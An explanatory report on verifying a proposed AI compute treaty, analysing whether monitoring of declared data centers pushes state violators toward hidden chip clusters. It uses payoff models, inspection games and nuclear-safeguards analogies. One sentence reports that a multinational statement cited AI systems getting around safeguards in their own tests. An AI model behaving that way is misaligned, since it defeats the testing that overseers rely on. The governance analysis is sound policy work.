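# Whether monitoring declared AI data centers pushes treaty violators toward hidden computing clusters

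## Background: what an AI computing treaty would monitor

An AI computing treaty is a proposed kind of arms-control agreement in which states would limit the computing power that goes into developing artificial intelligence and let outsiders check their compliance. Most of the checking would happen in data centers, the large buildings that house the specialized chips on which companies train and run AI models. Each state would report its data centers to a verifier, either the other party or an international inspectorate. A data center that a state has reported and opened to monitoring is a declared site.

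A state that wants to cheat can try to evade monitoring of declared sites by using a hidden cluster, which is a group of AI chips above the treaty's limit that a party has deliberately not declared. A violator is a party, usually a state, that is considering or committing a secret breach. Displacement occurs when monitoring makes cheating at declared sites so risky or expensive that a violator turns to a hidden cluster instead. How much displacement to expect depends a good deal on what the treaty counts and where it sets its limits.

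### Why chips

AI improves through better algorithms and more computing. Algorithms are ideas that people can carry across borders in their heads, while chips are expensive physical objects that very few companies can make and that a leading AI developer needs by the thousands. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes how narrow the chip supply chain was in late 2025. Nvidia designed the vast majority of AI chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, made around 90 percent of the most advanced processors. The Dutch company ASML was the only maker of the lithography machines those processors require, and two or three firms dominated the market for the specialized memory used with them. Scher and colleagues add the caveat that China was already developing its own supply chain.

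Limits on computing are also a second-best choice, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. They would prefer to restrict what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, and a model can be tested only once it exists. Developers can, however, calculate in advance how much computing the training will use.

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication. Analysts measure a training run, the process that sets a model's internal parameters, by the total FLOP it uses. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was still near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Analysts measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second. Since clusters contain different makes of chip, they convert cluster capacity into H100-equivalents, named after Nvidia's H100 chip. One H100-equivalent is 990 trillion operations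 per second on 16-bit numbers.

A compute threshold is the amount of computing above which a treaty monitors or forbids an activity. It can apply to the total computation used in a training run or to the speed of a cluster. A serious treaty probably needs both, because inspectors can count the chips in a room more easily than they can reconstruct what those chips have computed.

### What is in force in December 2026

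No agreement between governments limits the computing anyone may use for AI. The United States and China have so far agreed mainly to talk. In September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a communication channel for serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify. By November, the plan was for the dialogue to cover sharing testing methods as well as the communication channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

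Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on November 19. They agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a broader understanding on AI safety, but it is a short item on a financial news site and weak evidence for such a large claim. Nine days after the summit, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how even the military rule would work. None of these announcements includes a cap on chips or training runs.

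In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission went further, calling for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). In their statement, they cited recent cases of AI systems getting around the safeguards in their own tests (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*). An oversight body could one day become a verifier, but requiring tests of models does not limit computing. Trump rejected a slowdown that same month, and the industry executive who had proposed one conceded that a verifiable US–China limit might be out of reach (Hsiao, 2026, *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*).

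The existing controls on AI chips are one-sided. The United States decides which chips China may buy, and in November 2026 the best one available under license was Nvidia's H200, which Bessent called second-tier. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again to cover chips in third countries that Chinese firms rent remotely. These rules affect who gets chips, but they don't let either government see into the other's data centers. They may also make a future treaty harder to verify. AsiaOne quotes Bessent saying that China has ordered few H200s while it tries to build its own chip industry. Verifiers would have to monitor that industry too.

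### The MIRI draft

Researchers have gone further than governments. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a paper containing a full treaty text with commentary. MIRI is a nonprofit that wants to halt progress toward superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The researchers concede that the political will for the treaty does not exist and call their numbers best guesses. The text is still worth following closely because it sets specific rules that a violator would have to get around.

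The United States and China would lead the coalition and hold the first seats on its Executive Council. A technical body under the council would coordinate inspections. Each of the two powers would also do its own verification, on the assumption that neither would trust an international agency's findings without checking them.

The hardware rule would require any set of chips with a capacity above 16 H100-equivalents to be kept at a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would exceed the limit. Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, if the links between their host machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together on a job over a network. The last two conditions prevent an owner from avoiding the rule by splitting a cluster among several buildings.

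States would have 120 days to find these clusters, list them and bring them into declared sites. After that, they would submit an updated register at least every 90 days, giving the location, type and number of the chips and, where available, their serial numbers. Large data centers could stay where they are and remain privately owned. The owner of a smaller cluster might have to move it into a bigger facility and use it remotely.

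Many of the draft's detailed rules guard against diversion, which means taking chips out of the accounted stock for a forbidden purpose. The term comes from nuclear safeguards, where it applies to uranium and plutonium. A state must give 14 days' notice before it moves chips and must wait for approval. A broken chip counts as a working one until the technical body certifies its destruction; otherwise a state could write off good chips as scrap and install them somewhere else. Tracking of new chips runs from the factory to installation.

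The draft sorts training runs by total FLOP. A developer needs no permission for a run below 10²². For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer must submit the code, the data and an estimate of the total computing beforehand, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run in writing. Training above 10²⁴ is illegal. A lower ceiling of 10²³ applies to further training of models that existed before the treaty, because many are already public and nobody can recall them.

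The hardware limit is 16 chips because of how long a cluster that size would take to reach the training thresholds. Scher and colleagues assume that a violator trains with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and gets half of the theoretical speed in practice. These two factors cancel out, so 16 chips at 990 trillion operations per second each perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. At that rate, the largest legal undeclared cluster would reach the reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and the prohibited threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in two years.

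That margin shrinks if algorithms improve. The paper cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued, the verifier would have to find clusters a third of the size each year to keep the same margin, which is the main reason the draft restricts AI research as well as chips. It also means that 10²⁴ FLOP probably produces a more capable model in December 2026 than it did when the paper was written.

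### Known clusters and unknown ones

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper written largely at the research organization RAND, breaks the verifier's job into parts. Suppose a company reports that it has 10,000 chips in one data center and uses them to answer customers' questions. The verifier has to establish that the company has described this work accurately and that the work complies with the rules. It must also rule out unreported work, which the paper divides by where it runs, the distinction that matters most for displacement. The company could run unreported work on the 10,000 known chips, say at night, when customers are asleep. Or it could use other chips, in a data center or a scattered collection that the verifier doesn't know about.

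Baker and colleagues focus on large-scale computing, meaning thousands of chips running for several months. The MIRI draft is far stricter. Under its assumptions, 500 H100s would pass the prohibited 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over three weeks, yet Baker and colleagues do not aim to detect clusters that small. Optimism about verification in one paper therefore does not necessarily apply to the other.

Under current proposals, inspectors would monitor known chips on site, at least at first, and tamper-proof cameras would watch the hardware. Seals, which reveal whether anyone has opened a container, could protect server cabinets as they now protect nuclear material. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 23,000 seals and over 1,400 cameras in place. Meters would record power use, heat and network traffic. Traffic can help distinguish training from inference (running a finished model)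 because, with 2025 methods, training needs much more bandwidth between chips. A verifier could also require cables so slow that the chips would be fit only for inference. The operator would declare what the chips had been doing, and the verifier would rerun a sample of that work on a trusted computer and compare the results. The verifier would also estimate the site's total computing from the power readings and compare it with the sum of the declared jobs. A gap would suggest an undeclared job. Where these measures don't give enough assurance, Scher and colleagues would have the chips switched off and keep checking that they stayed off. Several of the technical tools are still unbuilt or untested, and Baker and colleagues expect that a state could get around them until research has advanced.

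A power meter measures only the building where it is installed. For chips at an unknown location, the verifier depends much more on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Scher and colleagues count secret projects on undeclared chips as a significant challenge, and say that gathering the known chips together may not provide enough assurance if a government tries to undermine the process in its own territory.

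### Three ways to break the treaty

A violator could misuse a declared site by disguising a forbidden training run as permitted work, omitting the run from its declarations, or tampering with the monitoring instruments. The site already has the chips, power supply and engineers, but it also has inspectors. Some misuse would involve only inference, running existing models without training new ones. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to speed the arrival of superintelligence much through inference alone, so they concentrated on detecting new training runs. Models have since become far more capable, and it is much harder for a verifier to distinguish dangerous inference from harmless inference than to detect a new training run.

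A violator could build a hidden cluster, using chips that it never declared or that it diverted later. No inspectors would be on site, but the violator would have to obtain the hardware and house, power and staff the cluster without the verifier or a foreign intelligence service noticing for as long as the work takes.

In an open breakout, the state expels the inspectors and openly puts its declared chips to forbidden work, and it can use all of them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their detection methods do not prevent this, so they rely on the threat of a response, which starts with diplomacy and sanctions and extends, as a last resort, to sabotage or military strikes on the hardware. Everyone would at least know from the declarations where the hardware was.

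## The argument that monitoring moves violations to hidden sites

Inspectors and meters at a declared site do little about a hidden cluster elsewhere. A government planning a secret violation can choose whichever looks better, so once monitoring has made declared sites the worse option, more monitoring there adds no deterrence. Deterrence then depends on how much the hidden cluster would cost, what it could do and how likely the verifier is to find it.

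Treaties are especially vulnerable to this problem because governments would negotiate the monitoring of declared sites in detail, so a violator would know which rooms had cameras and what the power meters recorded. It would also have written its own register and decided which sites the inspectors learned about. A clean inspection record would be hard to interpret, because inspectors would find nothing at the declared sites whether every serious violator had already left them or everyone was complying.

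Nuclear arms control offers some support for this argument. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) describes states seeking nuclear weapons as choosing their strategies to suit the monitoring they face. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that a system designed around declared nuclear facilities repeatedly missed undeclared ones.

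### What existing proposals monitor

For AI, the most systematic version of the argument comes from *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), by two researchers at the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory. It starts from the principle that if anyone has enough chips to break an agreement, those chips must be under outside control. It then divides the verifier's task into three sub-problems. "Preventing escape from the control regime" means making sure that monitored facilities don't break the rules. "Preventing uncontrolled resource acquisition" means tracking new chips from the factory into monitored facilities. "Detecting hidden capacity" means finding existing chips outside those facilities.

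They then sort the measures in eight published proposals, including the MIRI draft and the paper by Baker and colleagues, according to the sub-problem each measure addresses. Their tables list 15 kinds of measure for facilities under monitoring, 11 for new chips and 8 for hidden capacity. Counting a measure once for every proposal that includes it gives totals of 56, 34 and 30. Two of the eight proposals have no measure for finding hidden capacity.

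These counts are rough because they depend on how finely one divides the categories, and some of the sorting is debatable. For example, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025), one of the two proposals with nothing in the hidden-capacity table, would let states request surprise inspections of facilities suspected of exceeding the compute threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten file such inspections under monitored facilities, though they seem like a way to find hidden clusters. Outside the eight proposals, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) does address the problem, giving covert projects their own group in its catalog of 28 verification mechanisms. Overall, though, researchers have worked out many more ways to monitor known chips than to find unknown ones.

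Koopmanschap and Barten expect the imbalance to matter more over time, because a treaty has to lower its compute threshold as algorithms improve. Inspectors at a monitored facility check each chip individually, so a lower threshold doesn't make any one chip harder to check. But it makes hidden clusters harder to find, because smaller clusters look more like ordinary buildings and there are more buildings to consider. The four proposals that set a ceiling on training runs put it anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, and a lower ceiling means the verifier has to find smaller clusters.

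They conclude that if the verifier cannot find hidden facilities, "the regime monitors only the compute that actors choose to show." They don't infer that all research should move to detection, because progress there may be harder.

Koopmanschap and Barten's conclusion concerns what is technically possible. They deliberately leave out how to respond to a violation, and they don't ask whether a state that had an unmonitored way to break the treaty would find it worthwhile. They also treat monitoring at known facilities as sufficient, partly because inspectors can always cut the power as a last resort. Baker and colleagues are less confident in the monitoring tools, and if those tools can miss violations at declared sites, a violator has less reason to move to hidden ones.

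### Comparing the routes

Whether a state would take the hidden route depends on what it stands to gain and lose. Suppose a successful, unnoticed violation is worth V to the violator. The attempt costs c whether or not it succeeds. The verifier detects it with probability p, and in that case the violator gets none of the gain and suffers a loss L, from sanctions or something worse. The expected payoff of a route is then

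U = V(1 − p) − c − pL

Complying with the treaty pays 0. The violator takes the route with the highest U, or complies if every route comes out below zero.

In an example with invented numbers, misusing a declared site is worth 100 to a violator and costs 1, because the chips and buildings are already there. If detected, the violator forfeits the 100 and loses another 200, so the expected payoff is 99 − 300p, where p is the chance of detection. A hidden cluster is weaker and more expensive, so it is worth 60 and costs 10. With the same penalty and a 10 percent chance that the verifier finds the cluster, the expected payoff is 54 − 10 − 20, or 24.

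| Chance of detection at declared sites | Payoff from misusing a declared site | Payoff from a hidden cluster | The violator's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 84 | 24 | Misuse a declared site |
| 0.20 | 39 | 24 | Misuse a declared site |
| 0.25 | 24 | 24 | Either |
| 0.33 | 0 | 24 | Build a hidden cluster |
| 0.90 | −171 | 24 | Build a hidden cluster |

Raising the chance of detection at declared sites from 0.05 to 0.25 lowers the violator's best payoff by 60 points. By then the violator has moved to a hidden cluster, where the payoff is 24, which is still better than complying. Spending more on inspectors to raise the chance of detection at declared sites to 0.90 doesn't reduce that payoff.

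To deter the violation completely, the verifier has to bring every route down to zero. Setting U to zero gives the detection probability that each route requires:

p = (V − c) / (V + L)

For declared sites this is 99/300, or 0.33, and for the hidden cluster it is 50/260, or about 0.19. The figure is lower for the hidden cluster because the cluster is worth less and costs more. In this example the verifier already finds one hidden cluster in ten and would need to find about one in five, which is much easier than finding them all.

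Monitoring that fails to deter a violator can still reduce the damage. The violator's expected payoff has fallen from 84 to 24. Before costs and penalties, its expected gain from forbidden work has fallen from 95 (a 95 percent chance of 100) to 54 (a 90 percent chance of 60). If the danger to everyone else is roughly proportional to that gain, monitoring has reduced the danger by more than 40 percent. That assumption may be wrong, because a secret project that is short of safety staff could be more dangerous for its size than an open one.

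If a hidden cluster cost a state 40 instead of 10, its payoff from building one would be −6, and raising the probability of detection at declared sites above 0.33 would fully deter it from violating the treaty. Displacement is therefore mainly a problem with states that could build a hidden cluster fairly cheaply.

Gan (2026) also finds that monitoring can deter violations even when detection is far from certain. *Agreements Have a Clock* uses game theory to model an AI pause between a leading country and a follower. In its main example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep to the pause and 1.0 if the pause collapses into a race. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if it isn't caught in time, but if it is, the race begins. It therefore risks losing 1.5 to gain 0.7, and a 32 percent chance of detection is enough to make cheating unattractive. Gan notes that the values are illustrative,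 and at that level of monitoring a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time.

Gan's game includes only one kind of secret advance. If a violator can choose among several routes, the verifier needs a 32 percent chance of detection on whichever route suits the violator best. A verifier with a 90 percent chance of detecting violations at declared sites but a 10 percent chance of detecting hidden clusters would fall short.

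### Inspection games

Mathematicians have studied problems like this, called inspection games, since the 1960s. An inspector has too few resources to check everything, and the other player knows it. *Inspection games*, a survey by Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), explains that the inspector must therefore think strategically about where to use those resources. Arms control was one of the earliest applications, and later work covers tax audits, pollution and fare dodging.

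Suppose an inspector has one inspection to use over two periods, and the violator can see when it happens. The violator gains 1 from an undetected violation and loses 1 if the inspector is there. If the inspector always came in the same period, the violator would act in the other one. According to the formula in *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel 2016), the inspector should come in the first period with probability 1/3, which makes the violator's expected gain the same in either period. Violating at once yields 2/3 − 1/3, or 1/3 on average. Waiting also yields 1/3 on average, because the second period is safe only if the inspector has already come.

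*Inspection Games with Local and Global Allocation Bounds* (Deutsch, Golany and colleagues, 2013) applies the same reasoning to places. In its first example, a violator can choose among seven sites, worth 30, 25, 20, 18, 12, 10 and 7 to it. Each unit of inspection reduces the payoff at a site by 1. The inspector should put the first 5 units into the most valuable site, which lowers its payoff to 25. The inspector should then divide further units between the top two sites until both are worth 20, then include the third, and so on. With 122 units, every site is worth zero and the violator complies.

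In the second example, the inspector can spend at most 8 units on the site worth 18 and at most 7 on the site worth 12. The limit of 8 leaves a payoff of 10 at the first site, whatever the budget. Bringing all the richer sites down to 10 takes 55 units, and any beyond that are useless. This is the displacement argument in its simplest form, with the hidden cluster as the site that the verifier cannot inspect enough.

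A larger budget can even make the inspector worse off. In the seven-site example, an inspector with a budget of 6 does worse than one with 5, because the violator starts to split its violations between the richest site and the second richest, which is still inspected very little. Similarly, in the table above, the violator moves to the hidden cluster when detection at declared sites passes 0.25. The verifier's chance of catching it then drops from 25 percent to 10 percent, so an inspectorate that measured its success by the number of violators caught would think it was getting worse.

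That conclusion would be too pessimistic. Deutsch and colleagues' result is about how closely inspections match violations, and their calculation ignores that violations do more damage at some sites than at others. As the violator in the table moves to the hidden cluster, the verifier catches fewer violations, but each one does less damage, and the violator's expected gain falls from 75 to 54.

### Acquisition path analysis

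Nuclear inspectors make these choices in practice, within a budget. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses acquisition path analysis, which identifies every plausible sequence of steps by which a particular state could obtain material for a bomb. Vincze, Mesojedec and colleagues describe Pathfinder, a software tool that the agency developed so that its staff would do the analysis the same way for every state. The agency then sets detection targets for individual steps on a path.

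Listner, Canty and colleagues, in *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*, combine the method with game theory. They first draw a network whose points are forms of nuclear material and whose links are processes that turn one form into another. A link can be diversion from a declared facility, misuse of a declared facility, undeclared import, or processing at a clandestine plant. The analyst removes links that don't apply, so a state without a declared enrichment plant has no link for misusing one, but clandestine enrichment stays in the network for every state. An AI verifier would have reason to include hidden clusters for every state too, even one whose declared sites were few and compliant.

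Experts grade each link from 0 to 3 for technical difficulty, time and cost, and software lists all the paths to a bomb in order of attractiveness. The list includes the unattractive paths, since a state might choose a slow and expensive one because nobody is watching it. For each path, the state's payoff is the value of success times the probability of escaping detection, minus a penalty times the probability of detection. This is almost the same as the formula for U. The main difference is that Listner and colleagues reduce the value of success on difficult paths instead of subtracting a separate cost.

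The analysis of paths with several steps is useful for AI too. A violator escapes detection only if it goes unnoticed at every step, so the chances of going unnoticed at each step multiply. A hidden cluster requires someone to obtain the chips, install them and run them for months. If the verifier has a 7 percent chance of noticing each of these three steps, and the chances are independent, it has about a 20 percent chance of noticing at least one. That would be just enough to deter the violator in the invented example. A verifier may not need a method that is good at finding hidden clusters if it has several weak ones that don't fail together.

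Much the same group of researchers has extended the approach beyond routine safeguards. *A strategic model for state compliance verification* (2016) applies it to arms control and disarmament treaties more generally, and *Acquisition Path Analysis Modeling Using the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (Stein, Rezniczek and colleagues, 2016) uses the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a test case.

All of these models require an estimate of the chance of finding an undeclared facility, and nobody had a good way to make one when Listner and colleagues wrote. They suggest four methods. The simplest is to assume that a full effort against undeclared facilities would work as well as a full effort at declared ones, which they put at 90 percent, and that half the effort would work half as well. They admit that nobody could really check this. An inspectorate could also count past successes and failures,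 though few cases are known. The other two methods are to calculate how likely each piece of evidence would be if a secret plant existed, and to estimate the errors at each stage of intelligence work. Both depend heavily on expert judgment.

This gap can distort spending. An agency can show its funders what another camera at a declared site achieves, but it has much more trouble showing what another satellite image analyst achieves. Listner and colleagues want estimates for undeclared facilities, even rough ones, partly so that the agency can justify how it divides its money. AI verifiers would face the same pressure to spend on work whose results they could measure.

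### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose, in the invented example, that the verifier has 10 units of money to spend. The chance of detection starts at 5% for declared sites and 10% for hidden clusters. Each unit raises that chance by 5 percentage points if spent on declared sites, but only 1 point if spent on finding hidden clusters.

If the verifier spends all 10 units of its budget on declared sites, the probability of detection there rises to 0.55, and the violator builds a hidden cluster for a payoff of 24. The verifier does better to spend 4 units on declared sites, which makes the two routes equally attractive, and then divide the rest so that both payoffs fall together. Each further unit spent on declared sites lowers the payoff from a violation there by 15 points, while each unit spent searching for hidden clusters lowers the payoff from building one by only 2.6. The verifier therefore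 has to put about 85 percent of the remaining money into the search to keep the payoffs equal. In total, it spends 4.9 units on declared sites and 5.1 on the search, and the violator's best payoff falls to 10.7. Full deterrence would take 14.8 units.

So the verifier starts with whichever route is most attractive to the violator. Once the routes are equally attractive, it spends most on the one where each unit of money achieves least. This is right as long as searching meaningfully improves the chance of finding a hidden cluster, although it will look wasteful to anyone who judges each program separately. If a unit of money raised that chance by only a tenth of a percentage point, the search alone would need 92 units, and the verifier should look for another way to make the hidden route less attractive.

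Chip tracking is one way to deter hidden clusters, because it makes hardware harder to obtain in secret. In the example, the violator would give up on a hidden cluster if its cost rose from 10 to 34, even with no improvement in detection. A heavier penalty would also work, but at a 10 percent chance of detection, the violator's loss if caught would have to rise from 200 to more than 440, and the threat would have to be believable. Heavier penalties would also deter misuse of declared sites.

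Baker and colleagues expect whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence to help against violations at both known and hidden data centers. An engineer who reports a secret project, for example, may know about either kind of site. A verifier should probably fund these methods before buying more cameras for known data centers.

A verifier that lacks the budget to deter violations fully can minimize the violator's payoff by making declared and hidden sites equally attractive for cheating. But a violation at a declared site may do more damage because the computers there are more powerful. The verifier might therefore want to displace violations to hidden sites, and spend slightly more on monitoring declared sites than an equal balance requires, so that a state determined to cheat uses the weaker cluster.

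In Gan's model, each country accepts monitoring only if it costs less than the country gains from cooperating. With the other inputs unchanged, doubling the cost of monitoring makes the agreement impossible from the start. Overspending on declared sites could therefore make the parties unwilling to have a treaty at all.

### How far to trust the model

The calculations treat the violator as a single decision-maker with access to both routes. A state contains companies, ministries and armed services whose options differ. A company that wants to exceed its training limit may have no means of building a hidden cluster, so monitoring its data center could deter it completely. A military service may already have guarded buildings with their own power supply, and little access to commercial data centers. It would probably have chosen a hidden site even without monitoring.

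Rational violators can also be very hard to deter. If a government values a hidden cluster at 1,000 instead of 60, and costs and penalties stay the same, the verifier needs an 83 percent chance of finding it. Suspicion also makes deterrence harder. In Gan's example, a country that keeps to the pause while its rival advances gets only 0.6, less than it would get from an open race, so a government that expects its rival to cheat no longer sees compliance as the safe choice. False alarms make compliance less attractive too, and Listner and colleagues include them in their game as a cost to an innocent state. An overly aggressive search for hidden clusters could therefore do some harm.

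Violators are deterred by the chance of detection they perceive, which may be far from the true chance. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) therefore recommends setting the detection goal according to how the evader sees the risks and rewards. The two sides will have similar beliefs about the chance of detection at declared sites, because they negotiated the monitoring equipment. At hidden clusters, detection depends heavily on intelligence methods that the verifier keeps secret.

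Under the formula, this uncertainty does not by itself deter violations. A state that thinks its chance of detection is equally likely to be 2 percent or 36 percent should behave as though it were 19 percent. Uncertainty deters only if the government is cautious enough to plan for the higher figure. Secrecy also has a drawback, since inspectors sometimes do better by announcing a random schedule and committing to it. In von Stengel's model of such a commitment, the potential violator obeys the rules for as long as any inspections remain. A verifier can commit to a random schedule of visits to declared sites, but it can hardly publish its plans for finding a hidden cluster.

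Detection also has to come in time. The formula assumes that a violator gains nothing once it is caught, but a state that has already trained its secret model may keep most of the benefit. *Timely inspection and deterrence* addresses this with a critical time, the longest inspectors can take to detect a violation. In Gan's example, the leading country has 12 months to respond to a secret advance if it happens at the start of the pause. After two years it has less than 6, because computing capacity keeps growing while the models don't improve. The monitoring needed for deterrence roughly doubles over the same period. The formula doesn't fit open breakout, because the state doesn't try to avoid detection and is betting that it can finish before anyone stops it.

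A violator could also use both routes at once. Deutsch and colleagues allow at most one certain violation at a time, and so does the invented example. Suppose the state misuses a declared site and builds a hidden cluster, the gains add up, and detecting either violation exposes both but brings only one penalty. When the probability of detection is 0.25 at declared sites and 0.10 for hidden clusters, doing both has a payoff of 32, compared with 24 for either alone. The verifier can still deter the combination by raising these probabilities to 0.33 and 0.19, which makes the payoff from doing both negative too.

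The two routes can also depend on each other, which weakens the displacement argument more than anything else in the model. A violator that plans to fill its hidden cluster with chips diverted from a declared site must first get them past the inspectors there, so counting chips at declared sites makes the hidden route riskier too. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if the verifier can track all new chips into monitored facilities, it needs to search only for chips that were already missing when the treaty began.

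## The argument that being forced into hiding is itself a deterrent

Some supporters of an AI treaty accept that monitoring declared sites would push a determined violator toward a hidden cluster. They think the treaty can still work because a hidden project is much less promising than one in an ordinary data center. It has fewer chips and can't easily replace them. It also has to stay secret until the work is done, while other governments threaten to punish the violator or destroy the cluster if they find it.

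### Denial and punishment

This reply relies on two kinds of deterrence. Deterrence by denial makes a state expect its project to fail, while deterrence by punishment makes it expect to end up worse off even if the project succeeds. In the previous section's payoff model, denial lowers V, the value of the violation, and punishment raises L, the loss on detection.

Denial can work even if nobody finds the cluster, because a state that can hide only enough chips for a weak or slow project can do little harm. In a reply to critics who say that countries would simply cheat, MIRI expects verifiers to locate the vast majority of existing chips and practically all new ones. Hidden chips would wear out, so the unmonitored stock should shrink over time. The draft treaty would also restrict what a hidden project could learn from declared sites, where training above 10²² FLOP could use only approved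 methods. To test a new algorithm at scale, a hidden project would have to use its own scarce chips.

Small experiments are a bigger problem for denial. MIRI cites early research in which about two-thirds of recent AI innovations needed less computing power than 16 H100s, which anyone could legally own under the draft. A hidden project could therefore keep improving its algorithms while its hardware aged. MIRI proposes watching the researchers. It guesses that progress on frontier algorithms would fall to about a third of its current rate if the top 500 people stopped working on them. But that guess assumes people do the research, and AI systems are doing a growing share of it.

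Governments would also have trouble knowing whether denial was working. One suggestion is to run a closely supervised project with only as many chips as a violator might have and see how far it gets. MIRI is undecided about this, since the project might create the danger the treaty is meant to prevent.

Strategists often consider denial more stable than punishment and less likely to escalate, according to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). (MAIM, or Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, is a proposal to deter dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them.) But denial deters a highly motivated state only if its project is almost certain to fail. Otherwise, deterrence also requires the threat of punishment.

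### How frightened governments would enforce a treaty

MIRI assumes that leaders would sign its treaty because they believed superintelligence would probably kill everybody. It expects such leaders to tell other countries that they must accept monitoring or face almost any action needed to stop them, including the destruction of their AI infrastructure. If the treaty's checks left too much doubt, governments would spend billions of dollars improving them and then insist on more intrusive ones. MIRI calls this "verification at gunpoint", in which a suspected country would have to convince its rivals that it was doing nothing dangerous.

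Under the draft treaty, a state that receives a complaint has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself. If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, the accuser can ask the Executive Council for a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site. The host must let inspectors in within 24 hours of the council's call, and in the meantime officials may watch the site and search anyone who leaves. Each country would face at most 20 of these inspections a year.

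If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions. It can also recommend the draft's "Protective Actions," which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes. Scher and colleagues propose that a state using force must say publicly what it is targeting and what would make it stop, and that the other parties agree not to retaliate.

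The threat of losing hardware could strongly deter a country with a large AI industry, because a government that hid a few thousand chips would risk losing the use of all its declared ones.

The procedure has a serious weakness, though, because the draft requires the council to approve challenge inspections by consensus. Either the United States or China could therefore block an inspection of its own territory. Blocking one would look suspicious, and the other country could still act on its own intelligence, but by then two nuclear powers would be confronting each other.

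The precedents for force that Scher and colleagues cite give little idea of how force against a nuclear-armed state would go, because none of the targets had nuclear weapons. They cite Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, the bombing of Iraq in 1998 after it failed to comply with weapons inspections, and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025.

Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* considers the harder case of one great power acting against another, although without a treaty. Delaney gives a 60 percent chance that China would delay American AI development by at least six months, through cyberattacks, sabotage or worse, if it expected an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China did this, Delaney gives a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. These figures are personal judgments, but they suggest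 that a violator with nuclear weapons might reasonably doubt the threat.

### A violator that cannot afford one mistake

Cryptographers use the term "covert adversary" for someone who will cheat only if they are unlikely to get caught. Unlike an open attacker, who can try again after every failure, a covert adversary has to succeed every time, because a single failure exposes them. The verifier can therefore combine imperfect checks until cheating is no longer worth the risk.

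The arithmetic favors the verifier most when a project takes a long time. Suppose other governments have a 2 percent chance of discovering a hidden cluster in any given month. The chance that they discover it within n months is

P = 1 − 0.98ⁿ

The chance of discovering a hidden cluster is 38 percent over two years and 70 percent over five. Limiting a violator's chips can make discovery more likely, because a violator with half as many chips needs twice as long for the same training run. Doubling a two-year run to four years raises the chance of discovery from 38 to 62 percent.

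A smaller cluster is also harder to notice. If halving the cluster halves the monthly chance of discovery from 2 percent to 1 percent, the chance over four years is 38 percent, about the same as for the full-size cluster over two years. The violator still loses two years, which matters if the treaty is meant to buy time.

The formula probably exaggerates the risk of detection for a long project, because it assumes the chance of being found each month stays the same however long the cluster has been hidden. A cluster still undetected after three years is likely to be better hidden than most. Checks can also fail together. A cluster inside a large military base might be invisible to satellites, missing from public electricity records and staffed by people used to keeping secrets.

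But a violator running a hidden project cannot rehearse evading a foreign intelligence service the way a violator at a declared site can rehearse tampering with monitoring equipment. Someone planning to tamper can build a copy of the equipment and practice in private until the method works.

### What would count as proof

The covert-adversary argument assumes that a failed check proves cheating, but at a declared site it often won't. If a record of a computation doesn't match the inspectors' copy, the cause could be a secret training run, a hardware error or a bug in the checking software. A violator can blame a malfunction and, if the verifier accepts that, try again. If the verifier treats every mismatch as a breach, false alarms will soon destroy the treaty. The parties therefore need to agree on a series of follow-up checks that ends with a finding of either error or cheating.

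Hidden clusters are harder to find than violations at declared data centers, but they are also harder to explain away. Under the MIRI draft, an undeclared set of chips above the limit is a breach whatever the chips are doing, so inspectors have to prove only that the chips exist. *Refining MAIM* recommends this kind of rule and suggests drawing the line at chip manufacturing or large concentrations of computing. It criticizes threats that depend on what a rival's AI can do, since even developers have trouble predicting that. A government caught with a hidden cluster could still say, perhaps truthfully, that a company had hidden the chips without permission.

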